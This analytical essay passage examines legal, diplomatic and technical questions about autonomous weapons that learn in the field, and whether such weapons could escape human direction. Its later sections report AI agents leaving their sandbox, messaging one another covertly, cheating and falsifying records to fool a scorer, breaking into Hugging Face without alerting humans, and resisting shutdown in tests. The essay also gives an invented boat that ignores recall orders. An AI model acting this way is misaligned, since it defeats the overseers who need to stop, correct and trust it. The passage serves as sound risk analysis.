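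Under the test, a change counts as optimisation only if it does not increase the risk of an unlawful attack. For example, the gun must not learn to fire at targets closer to civilians than the first review assumed, even if it would hit more targets that way. If learning increases the risk to civilians or creates a new kind of risk, people must review the weapon again. They would have to ask whether the army was still taking all feasible precautions.

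Without that condition, the most dangerous kind of learning would pass the test. A weapon ordered to attack rocket launchers can keep the same stated goal while its recogniser changes what it classifies as a launcher. Under the condition, that change counts as a modification as soon as it puts more civilians at risk. But someone has to notice the added risk, and the weapon can't count its own mistakes because it has no correct labels to check against. The limit on distance has the same weakness, because a gun can keep its fire 200 metres from civilians only if it recognises them.

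### Learning in one direction only

Boothby finds it legally and ethically acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians and other protected people or objects more reliably, but unacceptable for it to learn to loosen limits that people set to comply with targeting law. For changes between these two, he wants tests that establish how the learning process is limited and whether all its possible outcomes would be lawful.

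This asymmetry makes sense because the law treats the two kinds of mistake differently. A weapon that wrongly spares a tank is less useful to its army, but it hasn't harmed anyone the law protects. Engineers can build the rule into a weapon by making it hold fire unless the learning recogniser and a frozen one both identify a target. Reviewers could approve that arrangement once, for the conditions in which the frozen recogniser's test results hold.

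A single learning recogniser is harder to judge by Boothby's rule, because one update can make it better at sparing some vehicles and worse at sparing others. Suppose that before an update it wrongly flags 4 of 1,000 ambulances and 2 of 1,000 tractors, and afterwards 1 ambulance and 6 tractors. A reviewer who tested it only on ambulances would conclude that it had learned in the permitted direction. Most learning by recognisers probably falls into Boothby's middle category, for which he asks for tests of every possible outcome, but nobody can list all those outcomes.

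### Reviewers in a war

Even a workable rule would need reviewers who can reach the weapons in the middle of a war and have enough expertise to examine very new software. Some neural networks arrive at answers in ways that even their builders can't explain in detail, so reviewers couldn't assume, as they normally do, that all the relevant facts about a weapon are available. Each weapon may also have learned something different, so reviewers who approve one drone would still know little about the next.

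Collecting suitable pictures for the tests would be harder than running them. To be 95 per cent sure that a drone's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers need it to classify about 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles without a mistake. The drone's own computer could process them in minutes, and a hundred drones could do so at the same time. But the pictures must resemble what the drone will see on its next flight, and a person must have labelled them. A depot near the front is unlikely to have 3,000 labelled pictures that match current conditions, such as that week's fog.

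Some researchers are working on weapons that test themselves and report when they have changed enough to need a review. Such a report could reliably show that the weights had changed, but it would be less reliable in showing whether the recogniser had got worse, because a drifting network can become more confident as it becomes less accurate.

States could at least compare their review methods. In the September talks, the British delegate thought the draft's clause on legal reviews was valuable mainly because it encouraged states to share their practices voluntarily, which could build confidence in how strictly other countries review their weapons. But Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data, which contain much of what a sceptical state would want to examine in a learning weapon.

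### The duty of constant care

Hua starts from Article 57 of the same protocol, which obliges armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. Hua thinks it far from clear that the law requires any minimum level of human control, which leaves open whether armed forces could meet this duty with a weapon that nobody can reach. The duty exists to protect civilians, so if a learning weapon spared them better by itself, requiring people to approve each attack, or to always be able to override the weapon, could work against that purpose.

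In place of control, she builds on a test proposed by another lawyer, Alan Schuller, which asks whether it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law of armed conflict. If it is, people need not control the weapon further after launching it. The test concerns only the result, not how the weapon reaches it. Someone watching a strong chess program play a beginner can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Similarly, a commander might not know how a drone will search a valley but still have good reason to expect that it won't attack the farmhouses.

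Hua then asks for a stricter standard, "optimal" predictability, because the law allows armies to cause only as much harm as military necessity requires. If designers could set a weapon to keep civilian harm as low as possible, an army that accepted a merely reasonable chance of compliance would cause harm it could have avoided.

This is a serious argument against treating human approval as valuable for its own sake, but it supports onboard learning less strongly than machine learning in general. An army's confidence that a weapon will comply rests mostly on tests, and a weapon that learns in the field has changed since it was tested. The chess program's record is good evidence because the program has not changed since it built up that record, whereas a recogniser that trains on its own guesses may get worse within a day. So a weapon that learns offline and then flies with frozen weights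 can pass Hua's test most easily.

A weapon whose only goal was to keep civilian harm low could achieve it by never firing. Designers therefore also have to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable for a given military gain, a judgement the law calls proportionality. If learning could change what they decided, the weapon could loosen its own limits, which Boothby rules out.

### One clause about machine learning

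In its December 2025 draft, the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) asked states to ensure that no weapon could "significantly" change its own mission parameters without human intervention, whether through "real-time machine learning" or otherwise. The group listed this among its measures for human judgement and control.

The word "significantly" drew criticism within weeks. On 28 January 2026, the group's chair consulted observers online, including states outside the convention, international organisations and campaigners. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some of them were uneasy about the language on machine learning, and about this word in particular. Some also pointed out that AI systems change continuously, and wanted the text to require that such changes lead to new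 training and technical support.

Without the word "significant", a drone that shortened its own patrol by a minute to save its battery would break the rule. But it is hard to say which changes are significant. After the recogniser in the earlier example drifted, it still classified 99 per cent of civilian vehicles correctly, so the change might seem minor, but the share of its targets that were wrong rose from 10 to 51 per cent. Many individually insignificant changes can also add up to a large one. A rule based on Boothby's asymmetry would be better. It could let a weapon tighten its parameters, by ending its patrol early or attacking less often, but not loosen them by any amount.

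The meaning of "mission parameters" matters even more. If the type of target is only the wording of the order, such as "rocket launchers", a recogniser that retrains itself in flight does not change the parameters. If the type of target also includes the profile that the software compares with its sensor readings, the retraining modifies a parameter and the clause restricts it.

Human Rights Watch leans towards the wider reading in its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It asks states to keep the clause, which it describes as an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's "target and mission parameters".

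Türkiye, which makes and exports armed drones, read the clause narrowly. Shortly before the group adopted its report on 4 September, the Turkish delegate put that reading on record. According to the unofficial United Nations transcript, Türkiye's view is that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation".

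The reference to navigation is harmless, since a drone that relearns how to fly in a crosswind has not changed its targets. Self-protection could mean dodging a missile, but it could also mean firing at whoever launched it. The statement also leaves open whether functions that operate within the parameters may include retraining the recogniser. Türkiye's reading does not bind other states, though a lawyer defending a learning weapon could cite it.

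Neither of these statements quotes the full clause, so they don't show whether "significantly" and the mention of machine learning were still in it after the final week. The authoritative wording is in the group's final report, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The clause's force also depends on the paragraphs around it. On 3 September, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots warned that a revised draft could turn the measures of control into an "optional menu", according to the United Nations transcript. Sri Lanka objected to the words "as feasible" in a neighbouring paragraph because an army in heavy fighting could claim that monitoring its weapons was not feasible. The revised draft also omitted an earlier instruction to states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. Germany accepted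 the deletion but said it still considered these issues part of any future negotiations.

Another provision of the December draft might restrict learning weapons more than the clause about parameters. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. A commander can limit the effects of a weapon whose target recogniser drifts by restricting how long and where it operates, but he needs to know roughly what it will attack to anticipate them. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states to keep the draft's prohibitions and not to weaken its description of autonomous weapons.

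### Reviews after modification

In the December draft of the same text, states "should" conduct legal reviews, and some observers complained in January that this turned an obligation into a recommendation. By 4 September the paragraph apparently said "must", since Türkiye's delegate included it in a list of paragraphs containing that word. She added that Türkiye took each "must" to reflect existing duties only. Each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations, and Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. On that reading, "must" creates no new duty for a country that had none before.

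A second part of the provision concerns weapons already in service. In December, it called for a review of any development or modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The text does not specify that a person must make the modification, so it could cover a weapon that modifies itself. Ukraine called this part an important safeguard and opposed merging it with the rule on new weapons.

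In September, delegates argued again about which adjective should describe a change that requires a legal review. By then some were discussing "substantial", which worried Belgium and Mexico. Britain preferred "material" because legal reviewers already know the term, and Mozambique thought it would be clearer. The choice makes little difference for weapons that engineers update twice a year, but it determines whether a weapon that updates itself every few minutes is ever due for review. If such a weapon's false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the change is small in absolute terms, but the weapon will wrongly flag twice as many civilian vehicles.

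The British delegate also explained that AI specialists call a system "traceable" if its history, the data that shaped it and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed. The revised draft of 3 September kept this requirement but removed "explainable". A weapon that learns would have more difficulty meeting such a requirement than one whose software is fixed, because every change would have to be recorded. A munition that explodes would destroy its record unless it had already transmitted it.

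### The conference of November 2026

The report then went to the convention's review conference, which meets every five years. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots joined, called for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

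The conference opened on 16 November and ran through the night into the morning of 21 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, states settled on "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". A group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters the path to a binding protocol was "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

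The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement that the others want. Most states support a treaty, although the counts measure different kinds of support. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. By the time of the conference, more than 100 favoured a new treaty, according to a Guardian report relayed by InfoCom. The Red Cross says 163 states backed an October resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, and voting for one does not commit a state to a particular text.

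### What the main parties want

The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not started negotiations on a binding treaty. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. According to A News, Stop Killer Robots wants to ban those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. Neither proposal singles out onboard learning. A weapon that retrains its recogniser while out of contact would be an obvious candidate for a ban on unpredictable weapons, but one that only adapts its steering might not be. A treaty with such a ban would need a test of unpredictability, and the argument over "significantly" suggests that states would find it hard to agree on one.

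The United States opposed a binding agreement and also objects to the vocabulary. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, its delegation refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that existing law does not require the stricter wording and that such wording could restrict legitimate military capabilities. The difference between the two phrases could be large for a weapon that learns. A commander who sincerely relies on last week's test results is acting in good faith, even if the recogniser has changed since. Whether he has also shown care would depend on what he knew about the learning. Later drafts adopted neither side's phrase. By September the text used "control and human judgment". Greece told the United Nations meeting that it could support this wording because the text made clear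 that humans exercise the control.

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. He agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its form. Russia welcomed the group's report and hoped that the conference would endorse it. The Guardian reported that Russia then obstructed stricter limits in November by drawing out the talks.

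Of the three, only China has made learning part of its definition of the weapons it would ban. In a 2018 paper for the UN group, it listed five characteristics of such a weapon. The weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and evolves, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

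A weapon would need all five characteristics to fall under the definition, so adding evolution makes the ban narrower. It would not cover a learning drone with a working off switch, or a drone that nobody could stop but that did not learn. It is also unclear whose expectations count. If engineers build a recogniser to adapt to camouflage and it starts attacking tractors under nets, they might say that it had adapted as they expected, but badly. In September 2026 China supported developing rules within the convention and welcomed the group's report, although it had told the other delegations the day before the report was adopted that some of China's concerns were still unanswered.

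### The American directive

Until states agree on new international rules, armies depend on existing law and their own policies. The best known of these policies is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. As of March 2026, its latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive classifies weapons by what the human operator does, not by how advanced the technology is, so it covers a weapon whether or not the weapon learns.

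The 2023 version also treats a change in how a system operates, for example through machine learning, as a reason to test the system again. That suits offline learning, because engineers can retrain a recogniser at the base, test it and load it back. If the rule were applied strictly to onboard learning, a weapon would have to stop attacking after its first relevant update and wait for testers to examine it. A weapon without a communications link would have to end its mission as soon as it learned something about its targets. The Pentagon might instead test the learning process as a whole before launch and count every later version as covered, but then its testers would face the same endless list of possible versions as the lawyers. The directive is also only department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without approval from Congress or any other country.

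## Could a learning weapon become an agent and escape human direction?

No weapon known today could escape human direction for long, because all of them depend on people for fuel, ammunition and repair. Learning in the field doesn't remove that dependence. To escape, a weapon would need planning software far more capable than a target recogniser, and it would have to operate for months without resupply or get its supplies from other machines.

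### What agency requires

A washing machine has autonomy in the military sense, though only in one task, because it finishes its cycle without anyone intervening. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals that are in some sense one's own, and nobody thinks a washing machine has such goals. A prisoner whose guards decide where he goes and what he does is still an agent, even though he has little autonomy in the military sense.

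Computer scientists use "agent" more loosely, for any program that acts to achieve an objective. Wood avoids that usage and assumes, without arguing for it, that current and near-future autonomous systems are not agents. He writes of their "action-outputs" instead of their actions because he thinks they only execute processes. Whether he is right depends on what agency requires.

The least demanding account of agency comes from early cybernetics, the study of self-steering in machines and animals. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow held that a machine behaves purposefully if it uses signals from its goal to correct its course. One of their examples was a torpedo that seeks its target. A homing missile therefore qualifies even if it doesn't learn, and so do a learning drone and a robot directed by a large language model (a network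 that can write plans and computer code after training on huge amounts of text). This account fits the way people talk about a missile "trying" to hit an aircraft, but it gives no reason to expect the missile to do anything other than pursue its target.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives a stricter definition, in which an agent is an individual distinct from its surroundings, is itself a source of activity, and regulates that activity by its own norms. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets this standard, because it would die without food. A missile doesn't, because engineers decided that a hit counts as success, and a hit destroys the missile. A learning drone can change how it flies or what it attacks, but its designers chose the loss function, and nothing is at stake for the drone if it scores badly. A robot directed by a language model may recharge when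 its battery runs low, but it still fails the test if the charge matters only for a task that somebody gave it.

Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) gives the classic philosophical account of acting for reasons. Someone acts for a reason when a desire, or a similar attitude, and a belief about how to satisfy it together cause the action. For example, she flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will turn it on. We can explain a missile's turns, or a drone's new habit of diving on camouflage nets, without beliefs and desires. A robot that writes out a plan before it moves is a harder case. It may write that the front door is locked, that its user wants the parcel delivered and that it will try the back door, and this text affects what it does next. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system has beliefs and desires or only reproduces the way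 people write about theirs.

Onboard learning doesn't turn a weapon into an agent on any of these accounts. A drone that re-estimated the wind for a year would only fly better. But a system can escape its maker's control without being much of an agent. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread to thousands of machines, faster than he had intended, and he couldn't stop it. Administrators needed several days to remove it.

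### Schraagen's bounded autonomy

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen argues that machines are autonomous only within limits, and that these limits make human control possible. He adapts the idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who pointed out that people can't weigh every option, so they build a simplified picture of their situation and settle for something good enough. According to Schraagen, a weapon also acts on a simplified model of the world and copes only as far as that model fits the situation.

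He starts from a strict standard by another human-factors researcher, David Kaber. For Kaber, an autonomous machine must be viable, meaning it can sustain the basic functions it needs to survive in its surroundings. It must also work without help and set its own goals and strategy. A machine that falls short on any of these is only automated. Phalanx, the ships' anti-missile gun, is built for conditions at sea and can work there without help, but it doesn't set its own goals, so it is only automated. Kaber thought no existing machine met the standard outside known, unchanging environments.

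Schraagen uses a looser standard of autonomy, under which such machines have some. A weapon with bounded autonomy performs a few functions for a limited time, within parameters and toward goals that people set. He separates "platform autonomy", the machine's ability to select and attack targets, from "mission autonomy", which covers what the machine should do and under what constraints. Mission autonomy belongs to people, often hundreds of them, including planners, designers, testers and lawyers. On this view, a loitering munition differs from a guided missile only in degree, because people programmed the target parameters of both.

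This describes today's weapons well, but Schraagen's limits are of two kinds. Some exist because the machine isn't competent enough, as when it can't cope with snow. Better engineering will reduce these limits, and a weapon that can cope with more situations has more chances to do something its commander didn't want. Other limits are set by orders, such as a boundary on the map, and they work only if the machine's software follows the orders as people meant them.

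Schraagen doubts that competence will improve as fast as enthusiasts predict. He points to self-driving cars, on which companies have spent more than $100 billion since 2010 while repeatedly missing their promised dates. Traffic is full of situations that engineers didn't foresee, and he expects war to be worse. The comparison now holds only partly. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, but it keeps them to areas it has mapped and tested, which is close to what he means by bounded.

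Schraagen also expects commanders to reject any weapon that rewrites its own rules, because they couldn't predict it or trust it to follow their rules of engagement. He is objecting to a definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, in which an autonomous weapon can at least change its "internal states" and "may" also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Schraagen takes this to require learning, which would exclude the Phalanx anti-missile gun. His reading seems too strict, because a gun that updates its estimate of where a missile is has changed an internal state, and the definition makes rewriting the rules optional. His prediction about commanders is plausible in peacetime, but in a war, a commander whose drones keep missing camouflaged vehicles may accept a less predictable weapon if it could find them.

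### When training instils the wrong goal

Schraagen's argument depends on the machine having the goal that people gave it. People choose the reward or the examples used to train a network, and the network learns whatever behaviour scores well. If several goals would have scored equally well in training, the network may have learned one that nobody intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

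Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a network can learn a different goal from the one its trainers intended. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The network had learned to go right, which in training earned the same reward as going for the coin.

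The reward in CoinRun was correct, so this problem differs from a badly chosen reward, and reading the scoring rules would not have revealed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case of a bad reward, in which a boat in a racing game kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. The designers of that game could have found their mistake by reading the scoring rules.

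Suppose engineers train a drone in simulation to fly to enemy radars, and the radar always stands on the highest hill. A drone that had learned to fly to the highest hill instead would pass every test, but in a real valley with a chapel on the highest hill, it would fly to the chapel. This can happen without any learning after launch, because a frozen network can already have the wrong goal when the army approves it. Learning in the field makes a wrong goal harder to detect, because testers who have ruled it out in one version haven't ruled it out in the next.

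Langosco and colleagues also found that the failure became much rarer when they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. That is encouraging for engineers who know which feature to vary, but the drone's engineers would first have to notice that all their training radars were on hills.

Still, the experiment is stronger evidence for control failures than for escape. The CoinRun network could not represent an off switch, let alone have a reason to avoid one. An unintended goal is a lasting danger only if the machine can also protect its pursuit of that goal.

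### What a lasting escape would take

To stay out of human control, a weapon would need a goal that it advances by continuing to operate, the ability to predict and block attempts to stop it, and access to power, ammunition and repairs.

Many ordinary goals favour continuing, because a machine can't finish a task after somebody switches it off. It doesn't need a fear of death or any liking for its own existence. Take an invented patrol boat whose planning software earns 1 point for each intruder that it reports and 100 points for obeying a recall order. If it ignores the order, it can stay out until its fuel is gone. The highest-scoring plan is to stay if:

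intruders expected per day × days of fuel left > 100

If the boat expects two intruders a day and has fuel for 30 days, staying is worth 60 points, so it obeys the recall and goes home. After some weeks at sea, its software learns that intruders are more common in these waters and raises the estimate to four a day. Staying is now worth 120 points, so the boat ignores the recall. Learning changed only its estimate of how many intruders to expect, not its goal or its rewards. Designers can avoid this by keeping the recall order out of the scoring and giving it to a separate monitor that turns the boat around.

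A loitering munition has no such incentive, because it reaches its goal by blowing itself up. A target recogniser has none either, because it labels images one at a time and makes no plans that a shutdown could interrupt.

To block an intervention, a machine would have to represent the people who might stop it, predict how they would do so and find a countermeasure. Recognisers and flight controllers do none of this. A jammed drone has not evaded anyone and would follow the next order that got through. Large language models can reason about people and off switches, at least in text, but they need far more computing power than a small drone carries. A weapon that relied on one would usually have to reach it over a link, which people could cut. The Morris program is an exception, because it resisted removal without representing the people trying to remove it. For a while it copied itself faster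 than they could delete it, which hardware can't do.

Supply is the hardest condition for a weapon, and it is close to what Kaber calls viability. Consider a small drone with a battery of 200 watt-hours that uses 300 watts to hover:

200 ÷ 300 = 0.67 hours, or 40 minutes

The drone can fly for only 40 minutes, no matter how its software has changed. A solar panel small enough for it to carry might supply 20 watts in full sun, so it would have to sit in the open for ten hours to recharge for another flight. It can't replace a chipped propeller, and it is unarmed once it has dropped its grenade. It could still kill people in those 40 minutes, which would be a grave failure of control, but people could regain control by waiting for its battery to run out.

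### What would weaken the barrier

Waiting works less well at sea. In 2019 an unarmed research vessel built by the American company Saildrone sailed around Antarctica in 196 days, using wind for propulsion and solar panels for its electronics. An armed vessel of that type could remain dangerous for months, though it would carry a fixed number of missiles, and salt, storms and barnacles would wear it down. A navy that found it could also sink it.

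Automated resupply would remove more of the barrier to escaping human direction. Armies have good reason to want depots where machines refuel and rearm other machines, because supply troops near the front get killed. If a depot serves any vehicle that presents a valid electronic key, a runaway boat with a key can refuel like the others. If a person has to release each load of ammunition, the boat can keep sailing but will run out of ammunition. Engineers are furthest from automating repair. Even a fully automated depot needs deliveries from factories, and people can stop those deliveries.

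If drones share updates across a fleet, an unwanted behaviour can outlast the drone that learned it. A drone can learn the behaviour during its 40-minute flight and pass on its weights before it lands, and the next drone continues from there. Thirty-six consecutive flights cover a full day. The battery limits how long each drone can fly, but not how long the behaviour lasts. To remove it, the army has to find and replace every copy of the software, including any stored in drones that are out of contact.

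The barrier is lowest if one model in a data centre directs many weapons. That model runs on grid electricity, and technicians replace its broken parts without knowing what it is planning. A mistake in it affects every weapon at once. But it depends on its links to the weapons, and people know where the building is. They could cut it off within minutes if they noticed the problem and were willing to lose the use of all its weapons.

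### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was a copy of a language model using software tools to work through a task. The agents had no weapons, but the case is the best-documented example of AI systems acting together against their instructions.

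OpenAI had given the agents difficult computer security exercises and meant each one to work alone. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in the attack. Nearly all were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

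The agents were trying to pass their exercises, many of which were probably impossible. There were 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. But they believed the scoring software would check how they had got them, so they looked for a way to fool it and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. The software did not check this, so they could have handed in the answers they already had.

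Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing because the results might help the others, so survival was not the motive. Many wrote that the attack was unethical or went beyond their task, but most of those continued anyway. A few refused. Wijk and colleagues found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. The agents put much work into falsifying records of their actions, almost always to deceive the automated scorer and only rarely, as far as the investigators could tell, people.

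The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They caught the copies making mistakes and could not rule out that the copies had misled them. The main events are well established, because the messages survive and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion independently. What the agents were trying to achieve is less certain.

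### Were the models learning at the time?

The agents carried out their attacks during evaluations, in which engineers run a finished version of a model to measure what it can do. An evaluation doesn't normally change a model's weights, so the agents' weights were almost certainly fixed during the attacks, as they would be in a weapon that doesn't learn in the field. OpenAI didn't stop all training connected with the research model until 25 July, but any such training was separate from the test runs.

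Earlier learning probably contributed. OpenAI reports that the research model was trained when agents had already found an unintended way to exchange messages and reach the internet. In some training tasks, agents earned rewards by cheating or by probing systems they were supposed to leave alone, and the training reinforced that behaviour. Both this behaviour and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more frequent as training went on. This increase fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, and OpenAI writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

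The agents' behaviour also changed a great deal during the attack, though their weights presumably didn't. Within days they had leaders, a division of labour, personal mailboxes and rules for vetoing one another's plans. They adapted through what they read and wrote, much as the quadrotor controller used its 16-number memory to adapt to a new propeller. Written notes could also pass a project from one agent to another without any change in weights. One agent running low on its computing budget wrote up its findings for a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others.

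### What carries over to weapons

The most relevant lesson for an army is that a model that can plan and take notes can still change its behaviour after its weights are frozen. A checksum of such a model's weights would have matched throughout the attack. Freezing still works as well as it did before July for a small recogniser without a memory.

A weapon could also be given an impossible task in war. Suppose a commander sends it to destroy a rocket launcher in a valley, but the launcher left an hour ago. A target recogniser with a timer would fly around until its time ran out. A persistent planner might widen the search, or attack something that could pass for a launcher in the mission record. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task can't be done, but a weapon without a communications link can't ask its commander for clarification.

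People were slow to react even though nobody was jamming their communications. An OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. In late June an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were already using the improvised message board, and they decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. A force whose drones are out of contact for much of the day is unlikely to react faster.

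Other parts of the case don't apply to weapons. The agents ran in data centres, and OpenAI paid for a budget of computing time for each one. They could fail at an attack thousands of times and try again, while a drone that tries something foolish crashes. They reached the outside world through a service that their test environment shared with other systems, whereas a weapon's safety timer can be a separate circuit with no connection to the planning software. Most important, no existing drone is known to carry a model of comparable ability. If such a model directed a group of drones from elsewhere, and the drones could exchange messages by radio, they would resemble the July agents much more closely.

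OpenAI's later tests give some reason for optimism. Its models were more than a hundred times less likely to break into off-limits systems when they had the instructions and surrounding software that customers normally get. But a low rate can still mean many incidents. If such a change reduced the share of missions that went wrong from one in ten to one in a thousand, about five would still go wrong each month in a fleet flying 5,000 missions a month.

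Experiments on shutting machines down are harder to interpret. In some runs of a 2026 test by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, a language model directing a robot dog prevented people from shutting the dog down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests that models resisted shutdown in similar software-only tests because they had received conflicting instructions, and reports that the resistance disappeared once researchers specified that shutdown took priority. This would not reassure a commander much, because orders in war often conflict and the order to stop may come last.

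### How likely is loss of control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by many experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise uses "loss of control" only for cases where there is no clear way to regain control. It says that existing systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without help. It also says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

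They published that assessment in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now writes that its models are reaching "a level of capability that could allow for real loss of control". One of the outside investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The incident did not meet the report's definition of loss of control. For several days agents did things that nobody had directed, but people had a clear way to stop them and used it once they understood what was happening. Most of the agents in the attack had already stopped by 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and they did not restart.

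Some researchers worry more about people giving up control than about AI escaping it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work, without any AI system seizing power. This seems the more likely danger with weapons, because it requires none of the conditions for escape. A weapon doesn't have to find fuel or outwit anyone if its army keeps refuelling it and approving what it proposes.

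A learning weapon could become an agent and escape human direction through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. An officer who approves 10 targets an hour has six minutes for each. If the enemy's machines attack faster and the army raises the rate to 100, she has 36 seconds. After a year without a serious mistake, her superiors let the software approve the routine cases, and later they move her to another job. Such steps are hard to reverse because, according to research on automation cited by Schraagen, people lose skills they no longer use, and the better an automated system works, the less able they are to take over when it fails.

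His expectation that commanders will refuse unpredictable weapons offers little protection here, because they would be handing decisions to software that had proved reliable. Learning could increase their trust by making the software visibly better every month, until few people remembered how to do the work themselves. The off switch might still work, but no government would dare to use it in the middle of a war if doing so left the country unable to defend itself.
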